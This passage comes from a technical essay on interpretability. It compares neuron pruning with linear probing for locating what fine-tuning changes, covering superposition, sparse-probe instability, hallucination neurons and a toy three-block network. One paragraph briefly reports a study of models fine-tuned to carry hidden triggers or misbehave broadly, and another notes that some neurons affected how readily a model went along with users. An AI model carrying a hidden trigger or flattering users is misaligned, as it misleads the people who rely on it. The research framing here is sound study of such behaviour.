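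Laubrock's work is firmer evidence that the two kinds of site can differ, because it traced the responsible weights to early blocks and found the states that carried their effect in later blocks. Jain and colleagues restored the letter counter's old count by deleting neurons, which makes those neurons a repair site. Showing that they also store what fine-tuning added would require a test on the weights, such as returning only those neurons' weights to their pretrained values and, separately, copying their fine-tuned values into the pretrained model.

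## Are single neurons the right unit, and is the chosen set unique?

Pruning works best when each neuron contributes to only one feature. If a neuron contributes to several unrelated features, deleting it damages all of them, and there may be no set of neurons that contains only what fine-tuning changed. Even if each neuron contributes to only one feature, several neurons may contribute to the same one, so a search that returns a dozen neurons may have found just one of many possible sets.

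### Superposition

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and argued that polysemanticity makes neurons a poor unit for understanding a network.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose that two neurons carry three features:

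$$A = (1,\, 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A later block can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The features interfere, but A still has the highest reading. If all three are present, they cancel and every reading is zero, so superposition suits features that rarely occur together.

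Deleting neuron 1 erases A and lowers the readings of B and C from 1 to 0.75. Deleting neuron 2 leaves A intact but turns B and C into the same vector, so later blocks cannot distinguish them. A researcher who tested only A would correctly find that A depends on neuron 1 but miss the damage to B and C.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this can happen when a network has enough room for its features but doesn't line them up with its neurons. For example, features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet both neurons respond to both features. A probe could separate the features perfectly, but deleting either neuron would damage both.

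### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for single-feature neurons with k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most $k$ neurons. They probed for more than 100 features in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked for neurons in early layers that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security". Many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because their other triggers mostly differed. Only one phrase of a given length can end at any token, so phrases rarely interfere with each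 other and are well suited to superposition. The weights suggested that the first quarter of the layers use superposition much more than the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues found middle-layer neurons that seemed dedicated to one kind of text, such as French or Go code. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning even if removing it barely affects the model's loss.

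Even neurons that seem to have a clear meaning may be partly misinterpreted. One neuron had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95 out of 1 for detecting the titles of research papers, but more than half of its activations were on section headings. The test data contained too few headings to reveal this.

### Newer evidence for neurons

Research from 2026 makes a stronger case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for a small set of neurons with which Llama-3.1-8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They replaced the activations of other neurons with averages and measured $m$, the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. For a chosen set $C$, they computed

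$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{only } C \text{ intact}) - m(\text{none intact})}{m(\text{all intact}) - m(\text{none intact})}$$

Completeness has the same formula, but with everything except $C$ intact. Ideally, faithfulness is 1, because $C$ is sufficient, and completeness is 0, because the model can't do the task without $C$. A set of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons came close to both. The low completeness score also matters for uniqueness, because if all the other neurons together cannot do the task, a smaller set of them is unlikely to do it either. Another successful set could still share some neurons with $C$.

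Sets of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons but not with output coordinates. This is a reason for caution about the letter-counting experiment, because some of the rows that Jain and colleagues count as neurons compute output coordinates.

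The comparison also depended on the scoring method. With integrated gradients, the sets of neurons were somewhat larger than equally good sets of features from sparse autoencoders. The difference in size disappeared when Arora and colleagues used a gradient score that treats nonlinear steps, such as the attention pattern, as fixed for each input.

They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. They chose the strength of each change separately, which made success easier. But in a further test on 50 such questions, changing one neuron made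 the model answer most of them with the state instead of its capital.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most apparent mixtures to a neuron's meaning growing gradually during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

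These percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages, which could count as part of the same job or a second one. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer a test that does not depend on naming each neuron's job. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those MLPs to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model could also distinguish passages that activate them from random text with 95% accuracy, though some neurons were still polysemantic.

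*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the answer is the fourth Gospel's author and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Deleting this neuron could affect both answers, even though its output has a single meaning. The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Neurons can therefore be interpretable even when no small set of them stores a fact.

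The number of neurons a model needs is still disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons must stay active on each token in 23 open models to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These results are compatible with the figure of 200 for verb agreement, because choosing between two verb forms is a much narrower task than preserving the model's full predictions. The number needed for a fine-tuned behaviour probably depends on how many different predictions the behaviour affects.

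Results from AlexNet, an older image classifier, also count against single neurons as the right unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, directions that combine many neurons, explained the network better than single neurons did. This could still fit Cammarata's account. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another old image classifier, but nearly all were interpretable after ordinary improvements to its architecture.

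The newer evidence therefore makes single neurons a reasonable unit for studying today's language models, at least inside the MLPs. But even if every neuron were perfectly interpretable, fine-tuning could still shift all of them slightly instead of changing only a few, and DPO did shift most of them slightly.

### Why a sparse probe can choose arbitrarily

Neurons with clear meanings can still duplicate one another. Researchers often train sparse probes by adding an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, to the loss. An L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares instead, and it affects the weights of correlated neurons very differently.

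Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both have an activation of 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A probe that outputs a score of 1 when the feature is present can use any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and all of them make the same predictions.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

The L2 penalty is lowest when the neurons share the weight equally. The L1 penalty is the same for every split, so a tiny difference between the neurons decides which one the L1 probe keeps. If noise in the training sample makes neuron 2's activation 1.01, a probe that uses neuron 2 alone needs a weight of 0.99. That is the lowest possible L1 penalty, so neuron 1 gets a weight of zero. With an L2 penalty, the weights are 0.495 and 0.500. Another sample might slightly favour neuron 1, and the L1 probe would then drop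 neuron 2.

The choice of penalty can also change which neurons get the largest weights. Suppose a probe needs a total weight of 1 across ten identical neurons and a weight of 0.3 on an unrelated neuron. An L1 penalty may put the whole weight of 1 on one of the ten, which then ranks first. An L2 penalty gives each of the ten a weight of 0.1, so the unrelated neuron ranks first.

A probe also doesn't measure which neurons the model uses. If the model relies on neuron 1 for its answer and neuron 2 becomes active at the same time, the probe may select neuron 2, even though deleting it would not change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse probes can miss important neurons that are redundant in the probe's data. They suggest removing the neurons already found and searching again.

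### Neurons that predict hallucinations

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict when it will hallucinate (give a plausible but false answer). Changing these neurons' activity also affected how readily the model went along with what users wanted.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested whether such a set is unique. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model, each with 348,160 MLP neurons. They took questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers kept only questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained an L1-penalized probe on the neurons' contributions to the residual stream and selected every neuron with a nonzero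 weight.

The probes needed only two to nine neurons. For Gemma, they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.974 on BioASQ, 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics, the first three only to Gemma. They measured the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no members in common.

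| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% of the set has a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative | 19 of 22 neurons |
| Stability when the training data are resampled | Mean Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Agreement between L1 and L2 selections | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| Effect of suppressing the set, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No significant effect beyond the random set | Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 0.9 points |
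| Overlap between datasets and models | Mean Jaccard index at or near 0 | 0 to 0.29 |

The 22 neurons are the total from three selections, including a repeat run on TriviaQA that selected ten neurons instead of nine. All the neurons selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open had a close correlate outside the set, as did seven of the ten on TriviaQA, so the probe had alternatives to most of its choices. It would help to know how often random neurons also have a close correlate. If most do, the result reflects redundancy throughout the model rather than anything specific to hallucination.

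To test stability, Cavus and colleagues drew five new training sets at random from the original data, with replacement, and selected neurons again using each one. The mean Jaccard index on TriviaQA was 0.47, which for two sets of ten neurons means about six in common. The resampled training sets shared many examples, so entirely new questions might have given less overlap. The L1 and L2 selections agreed on only 10% of neurons for TriviaQA, 25% for BioASQ and none for NQ-Open.

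The neuron sets chosen on different datasets overlapped far more than expected by chance, but only partly. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none. Yet a probe trained on NQ-Open predicted errors on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809, so two sets with no neurons in common can carry information about the same errors.

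The causal evidence is weaker. Setting nine neurons to zero in Gemma lowered its TriviaQA accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, and setting seven to zero in MedGemma lowered its BioASQ accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues conclude that random neurons did not reproduce the effect, but the random set in Gemma appears to have lowered accuracy to 48.2%. If so, only about 1 point of the 2.4-point drop was specific to the chosen neurons. Cavus and colleagues also did not check for damage to the models' general abilities.

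The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because suppressing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. One possible reason is that the selection kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, so it may have included neurons that predict correct answers. The researchers also counted refusals as wrong, so accuracy would have fallen if the models had become more cautious.

A set of neurons can therefore predict a behaviour, and slightly influence it, without being the only part of the model that does so. The thresholds are rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues say, and both models belong to the Gemma family. But the first three diagnostics all point to the same problem, and the arithmetic of the L1 penalty explains it.

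### Checking whether a pruned set is unique

Whether pruning keeps duplicate neurons depends on the method. The first-order score of Jain and colleagues rates each neuron separately, so two identical neurons get the same score and can both be selected. Trained masks are more like an L1 probe, because they may drop one of two redundant copies.

Most of the diagnostics still apply to pruned sets, with some changes. Researchers can recompute the pruning scores on resampled examples and measure how much the selected sets overlap. They can compare two selection methods, such as first-order scores and trained masks, instead of L1 and L2. They can also compare several fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model. Models pretrained separately are harder to compare because neurons with the same index need not be related.

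Correlation is less useful on its own, because two neurons can become active together but add different vectors to the residual stream. A better test would be to delete the neurons most correlated with the chosen ones and see whether the behaviour changes in the same way. Cavus and colleagues propose a similar control, in addition to the usual random neurons from the same layers, but leave it for future work.

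Passing the stability test would not prove that a set is unique. Suppose again that 1,000 neurons each help to suppress a behaviour and deleting about 91 of them restores it. If some neurons have slightly larger effects, every resampled ranking might select the same 91, even though hundreds of others could replace them. A more direct test is to exclude the selected neurons and search again. For the letter counter, failing to find another small set that restores the count of a's would be good evidence that the original 5 to 15 neurons were special.

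Even if the chosen set is unique, fine-tuning may not have produced it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend treating each finding as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a fine-tuned feature, that means running the same search on the pretrained model too.

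The hallucination neurons would probably fail this test. Gao and colleagues found that the neurons they identified also predicted hallucinations in the pretrained models, and concluded that these neurons had emerged before fine-tuning. Cavus and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show that fine-tuning created the neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) more directly compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. In models trained to have hidden triggers or to misbehave broadly, they found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. In such cases, a neuron may keep its original meaning, and fine-tuning may change only when or how strongly it activates.

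## How pruning and probing can disagree about the same model

Pruning and probing agreed on Jain and colleagues' letter counter. Probes could still recover the count of a's, and deleting a few neurons made the model output that count again. In other models, the two methods identify different blocks or neurons. A network small enough to check by hand shows that this can happen without a mistake in either method.

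### A three-block example

The network receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1, and outputs their product. Its residual stream has three coordinates: $a$, $b$ and an output coordinate that starts at zero. Block 1 has two neurons that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. They write

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1 = ab$$

to the output coordinate. If the inputs are equal, one neuron gives 2 and $z$ is 1. If they differ, both neurons give 0 and $z$ is −1. Block 2 adds nothing, block 3 is empty, and the network outputs $z$.

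Suppose that fine-tuning teaches the network to give the opposite answer, and does so by adding two neurons in block 3:

$$y = z - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = -z$$

At the input, the best-fitting logistic probe gives each answer a probability of 50% in every case, because the answer is a product of two signals, as in the Othello example. A line drawn by hand can classify three of the four cases correctly, so accuracy on a small sample may look better than chance. From block 1 onwards, the output coordinate determines the answer, so the probe is always right. Reversing the signs of its weights gives an equally accurate probe for the new answer, $-ab$. Both curves are therefore at 50% at the input and 100% after each of the three blocks. The original network has the same curves, although it gives the opposite output for every input.

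Deleting neurons from the fine-tuned network gives these results:

| Neurons set to zero | Output | Old answers right | New answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $-ab$ | 0% | 100% |
| Both in block 3 | $ab$ | 100% | 0% |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ only | Always +1 | 50% | 50% |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ only | Always −1 | 50% | 50% |
| Both in block 1 | Always +1 | 50% | 50% |

Probe accuracy jumps at block 1, where the answer becomes readable. Deleting the block 3 neurons shows that they turn the old answer into the new one, and in this model they also hold the only weights that fine-tuning changed. Deleting the block 1 neurons shows that both behaviours depend on them. At block 2, probes score 100% although there is nothing to delete.

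Probes trained on the original network and then frozen would have revealed the change. The probe after block 3 puts a positive weight on the output coordinate, so its accuracy drops from 100% on the original network to 0% on the fine-tuned one. Pruning also identifies block 3, so the two methods disagree about this network only if the researcher retrains the probes.

Deleting only one of the block 3 neurons changes half the answers but makes the network give the same output every time. Tiwari and colleagues saw something similar when they removed features that mattered to both their truth probe and the model's answers. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and the model did not become more accurate. Counting changed answers therefore can't show whether a deletion restored an ability or introduced a bias.

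With half the squared error on the old task as the loss, the first-order pruning score is 2 for each block 3 neuron and 1 for each block 1 neuron. The block 1 neurons have positive scores even though they compute the old answer, because the fine-tuned network gets every old answer wrong and destroying the product would make it right on half of them. Deleting the two top-scoring neurons restores the old behaviour, but deleting all four leaves the output at −1.

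A probe can also succeed after a deletion has damaged the computation. If only the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$ is missing from block 1, the fine-tuned network gives the right new answer in three of the four cases. A new probe still scores 100%, because

$$ab = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - a - b - 1$$

and $a$ and $b$ are still in the stream. The remaining neuron is active only when both inputs are +1. A network might compute that for some unrelated purpose, and the product would become linearly readable as a side effect. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* raises this possibility for language models. An XOR says whether exactly one of two features is present, which is the same information as the product here, and the post suggests that models may represent XORs linearly "by accident".

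### Layers that help before probes can read the answer

Differences between layers also appear in BERT. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) kept the pretrained weights in the first $k$ of its 12 layers, randomized the weights in the rest, and fine-tuned the whole network. They repeated this for every $k$ from 0 to 12 to measure how much the pretrained weights in each part of the network helped. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatical.

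They also trained linear probes for the same tasks on every layer of the original BERT. For the first six layers, probe accuracy was near chance on all three tasks. Yet those layers were useful when training data was plentiful, since keeping them and randomising the rest gave much better results than randomising everything.

The benefit of keeping more layers followed the probe curves much more closely with 500 training examples than with 5,000 or 50,000. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that with a large dataset the network can learn a substitute for the middle and later layers, while with a small one it still depends on what those layers already compute. That would make fine-tuning on very little data closer to probing, which leaves the network unchanged.

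The three-block network shows how a layer can help even when a probe can't read the answer from it. A linear probe at the input can't read the product of $a$ and $b$, but a later block can learn to compute it if both are available. Likewise, BERT's early layers may provide information that the model can learn to turn into an answer during fine-tuning.

These ingredients seem to depend on how layers work together. When Tamkin and colleagues shuffled the pretrained layers before fine-tuning, average performance fell almost to that of a randomly initialised network, so the layers did not merely provide well-scaled starting weights. The useful layers also differed by task. Most of the benefit for question answering came from the first four layers, while randomising three consecutive middle layers was particularly harmful for sentiment.

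Randomising one layer at a time had little effect, except for the first layer on the grammar task. This may reflect redundancy, but the reset layer could also relearn, and its neighbours could guide that learning. The study therefore measures the value of pretrained weights as a starting point, but does not show which layers a finished fine-tuned model uses.

To find out whether a trained network depends on a layer, a researcher can change that layer and test the network without retraining it. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer at a time in trained image classifiers to the random weights it had before training. In a small network for handwritten digits, resetting the first layer ruined performance, while resetting any later layer did little harm. But giving any layer new random weights reduced the network to guessing, so the rest of the network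 still depended on the later layers' particular starting values. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously explain which layers could be reset safely.

The equivalent test for a fine-tuned transformer is to return one block to its pretrained weights, a coarse version of the grafts that Panigrahi and colleagues used. If the new behaviour survives, the change to that block was not necessary by itself, though it may still matter in combination with other changes. Zhang and colleagues could harmlessly reset many layers of a 152-layer image classifier one at a time, but the classifier performed poorly when they reset all of those layers together.

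### Differences in depth after fine-tuning

Laubrock found a mismatch between frozen probes and the responsible weights in finished models. He trained probes on pretrained models to distinguish human from AI writing and applied them to the post-trained versions, and also did the reverse. The probes lost almost no separation on the tokens of the text. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in $d'$ in the upper third of the network. $d'$ measures how well two groups are separated (0 is chance, and negative values mean the order is reversed).

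The frozen probes deteriorated mainly in later layers, but the early weights were enough to determine whether the model could make the distinction. Laubrock tested the weights directly by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. In the 32-layer model Apertus, supervised fine-tuning had lowered the $d'$ of the model's own answers about textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the pretrained model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, while the opposite hybrid scored −0.50.

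The two results are compatible because changing an early layer alters the input to every later one. In the three-block network, frozen probes failed at the block that had changed. In a deeper network, the effect of a change can take several blocks to reach the token and direction that a probe measures. But the size of the effect in Apertus is uncertain, because both hybrids fell outside the range between the two original models, and small disturbances can reorder a model's judgments when it performs close to chance. On short chat messages, the first 8 fine-tuned layers did not reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, although the first 8 pretrained layers removed it.

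In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) studied sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", in which John is the one leaving, although Mary is the nearer name. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, probes identified the right person in 90% of such sentences, but the model answered only 25% of questions about them correctly. The researchers then patched activations layer by layer. In the base models, patching best restored the right answer at the layer where the probe was also most accurate. In the instruction-tuned models, the best layer for patching was about ten layers after the probe's best layer. Patching there raised accuracy on these questions by 37 percentage points, while steering along the probe's direction had no effect.

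This would be a clear case of instruction tuning separating the two locations, but the evidence is thin. The benchmark has 48 sentences in three languages, and only half are of the "promise" type. In the smaller models, probe accuracy also depended on whether the training data included the same verbs, so those probes may have detected the verb rather than who was leaving. The accuracy of a probe that detects the verb would peak before the point where the model identifies who is leaving.

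Within a single model, probe accuracy can be high where causal effect is low, and the reverse. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count objects in simple images. This type of model uses one token for each image patch and a summary token for the answer. The researchers copied activations between images with different object counts and compared the effect on the model's answer with the accuracy of probes for the count.

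In the middle layers, probes predicted the total poorly from the tokens of individual objects, but copying the token of an object that appeared in both images could change the model's answer from one to two. In the final layers, probes could read the total from these tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer affected the answer. The architecture partly explains why copying had no effect there, since information can't move from an object's token to the summary token after the last attention layer.

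The summary token showed another delay, with probes reading the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changing the answer only in the final layers. This pattern held across 20 pairs of images. Huang and Chang suggest that attention kept adding information from the object tokens, which would have overwritten the effect of an earlier copy. Patching differs from pruning, though, because it brings in information about another count instead of only removing something.

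### Neurons that predict and neurons that change the output

Pruning and probing can also select different neurons at the same depth. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared rankings of neurons for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, mainly in multilingual BERT. A neuron here is one of the 768 coordinates of a word's representation, not a hidden unit of an MLP.

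They used three rankings. Linear ranks neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe. Gaussian adds one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that most improves a classifier based on normal distributions. Probeless, which they introduced, needs no classifier. If $q(v)$ is the average representation of words with the value $v$, such as past or present tense, each neuron's score is its entry in

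$$r = \sum_{v, v'} \lvert q(v) - q(v') \rvert$$

Researchers usually judge a neuron ranking by how well a probe performs using only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov object that this mixes ranking quality with probe quality, so they tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. In about half of 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking in the correct order. The Gaussian classifier was usually more accurate, but it was also better at memorising random labels, an ability that doesn't show whether the neurons it ranks highly matter.

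They then changed the neurons inside the model. Setting them to zero did surprisingly little. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without producing more errors. As an alternative, they shifted the top neurons towards the average for another grammatical value:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i \big(q_i(v') - q_i(v)\big)$$

The multiplier $\alpha_i$ fell from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. An edit succeeded if the model predicted another form of the same word, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking succeeded in 37% of predictions and caused errors of any kind in 49%. Zeroing the same number of neurons succeeded in none and caused errors in 1%.

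The table gives the success rate in layer 12 at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for probing with small sets of neurons, but it usually did worst in the interventions. Probeless was generally behind the other two rankings in probing, but in the interventions it needed the fewest neurons for all three properties in layers 2, 7 and 12, with one tie. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that encode a property only partly overlap with those the model uses.

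However, the comparison favours Probeless. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference, so it pushes Probeless's top neurons furthest. A fairer test would shift the neurons from every ranking by the same total distance. This objection applies less to the Gaussian ranking's poor results compared with the linear ranking, since neither uses the averages directly, though the linear ranking overlaps more with Probeless.

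Shifting neurons can change a prediction that zeroing them leaves intact, because a shift can move the score much further. Suppose that 100 neurons each add 1 to a score when a word is masculine and −1 when it is feminine. Zeroing ten of them on a masculine word lowers the score from 100 to 90, so the prediction stays the same. Shifting each of the ten by eight times the difference between the feminine and masculine averages, which is −2, moves it from 1 to −15. The score becomes 90 − 150 = −60, and the prediction changes to feminine. Since shifting tests whether changes to the chosen neurons can outweigh the others, and not whether the model needs those neurons, a ranking that does well under shifting may still be useless for pruning.

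### The four possible combinations

For any block or set of neurons, a feature may or may not be readable, and removing the component may or may not change the behaviour. Each combination has several explanations:

| Result | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, and removal matters | The model uses the feature; the deletion does general damage; the deleted part carries something else that varies with the feature | Delete matched random parts and test unrelated tasks. Then reverse the feature and check that the answer changes to match |
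| Readable, but removal is harmless | The feature is a by-product; earlier blocks have already used it; another copy remains; later parts compensate (self-repair) | Train a new probe after the deletion. If it succeeds, delete the remaining directions as well. Check whether later parts change their output |
| Not readable, but removal matters | The component holds ingredients of the feature; the encoding is nonlinear; the feature is at another token; the deletion does general damage | Probe other tokens, and compare a nonlinear probe with the same probe on an untrained network. Then patch in activations from an input that differs only in the feature |
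| Not readable, and removal is harmless | The feature is absent or irrelevant there; the encoding is nonlinear and a backup exists; both tests use the wrong token | Run both tests on a model that is certain to use the feature. Then test other tokens and delete parts in combination |

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to continue strings such as "([{}])". Probes could estimate the nesting depth (the number of brackets still open) with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the depth directions did not lower accuracy. The models needed the attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner. Masking that link cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a random link.

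The transformers that Jiang trained from scratch had to output the depth itself. Deleting 32 directions chosen by repeated probing removed 83% of the models' accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions. Whether depth matters therefore depends on what the model has to output. "Unused" may also be too strong for the models of Sharma and colleagues. They intervened on the vectors that attention uses to compute its links and found that depth and distance influenced where the models attended.

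A probe can also succeed because of the wording of the prompts. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes to tell spatial tasks from logical ones in the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B. The probes were almost perfect at every layer because the two kinds of task use different words, but the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, the distinction was readable only in certain layers, and intervening on a single direction there had no effect. As in Jiang's experiments, a null result from one direction is weak evidence that the distinction has no causal role.

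A null result from intervening at one layer may also mean that later layers undid the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering along a probe's direction at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes on later layers detected the shift at first, but it disappeared within a few layers, which the researchers attribute to self-repair. When they steered a range of layers, the shift lasted to the output. Probes on later layers can also show whether a feature has returned after a deletion.

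When a feature is not linearly readable, a probe with a hidden layer may compute it from the variables that determine it, as it could compute the product from $a$ and $b$ at the input of the three-block network. Changing $a$ alone reverses the output, so these variables matter, but $a$ is not itself the product. To find where the network combines $a$ and $b$, a researcher would have to patch successive blocks and find the first one where copying the output coordinate alone changes the answer, which is block 1 in this network.

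Whether removing a feature counts as harmful also depends on the measure. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, using a task in which the model must work out who receives an object. On prompts where the name a feature responds to was the right answer, removing that feature reduced the name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 in the model's raw scores. Yet with fifteen such features removed at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. These features therefore belong in the row for harmless removal if the measure is accuracy, but in the row above it if the measure is the size of the lead.
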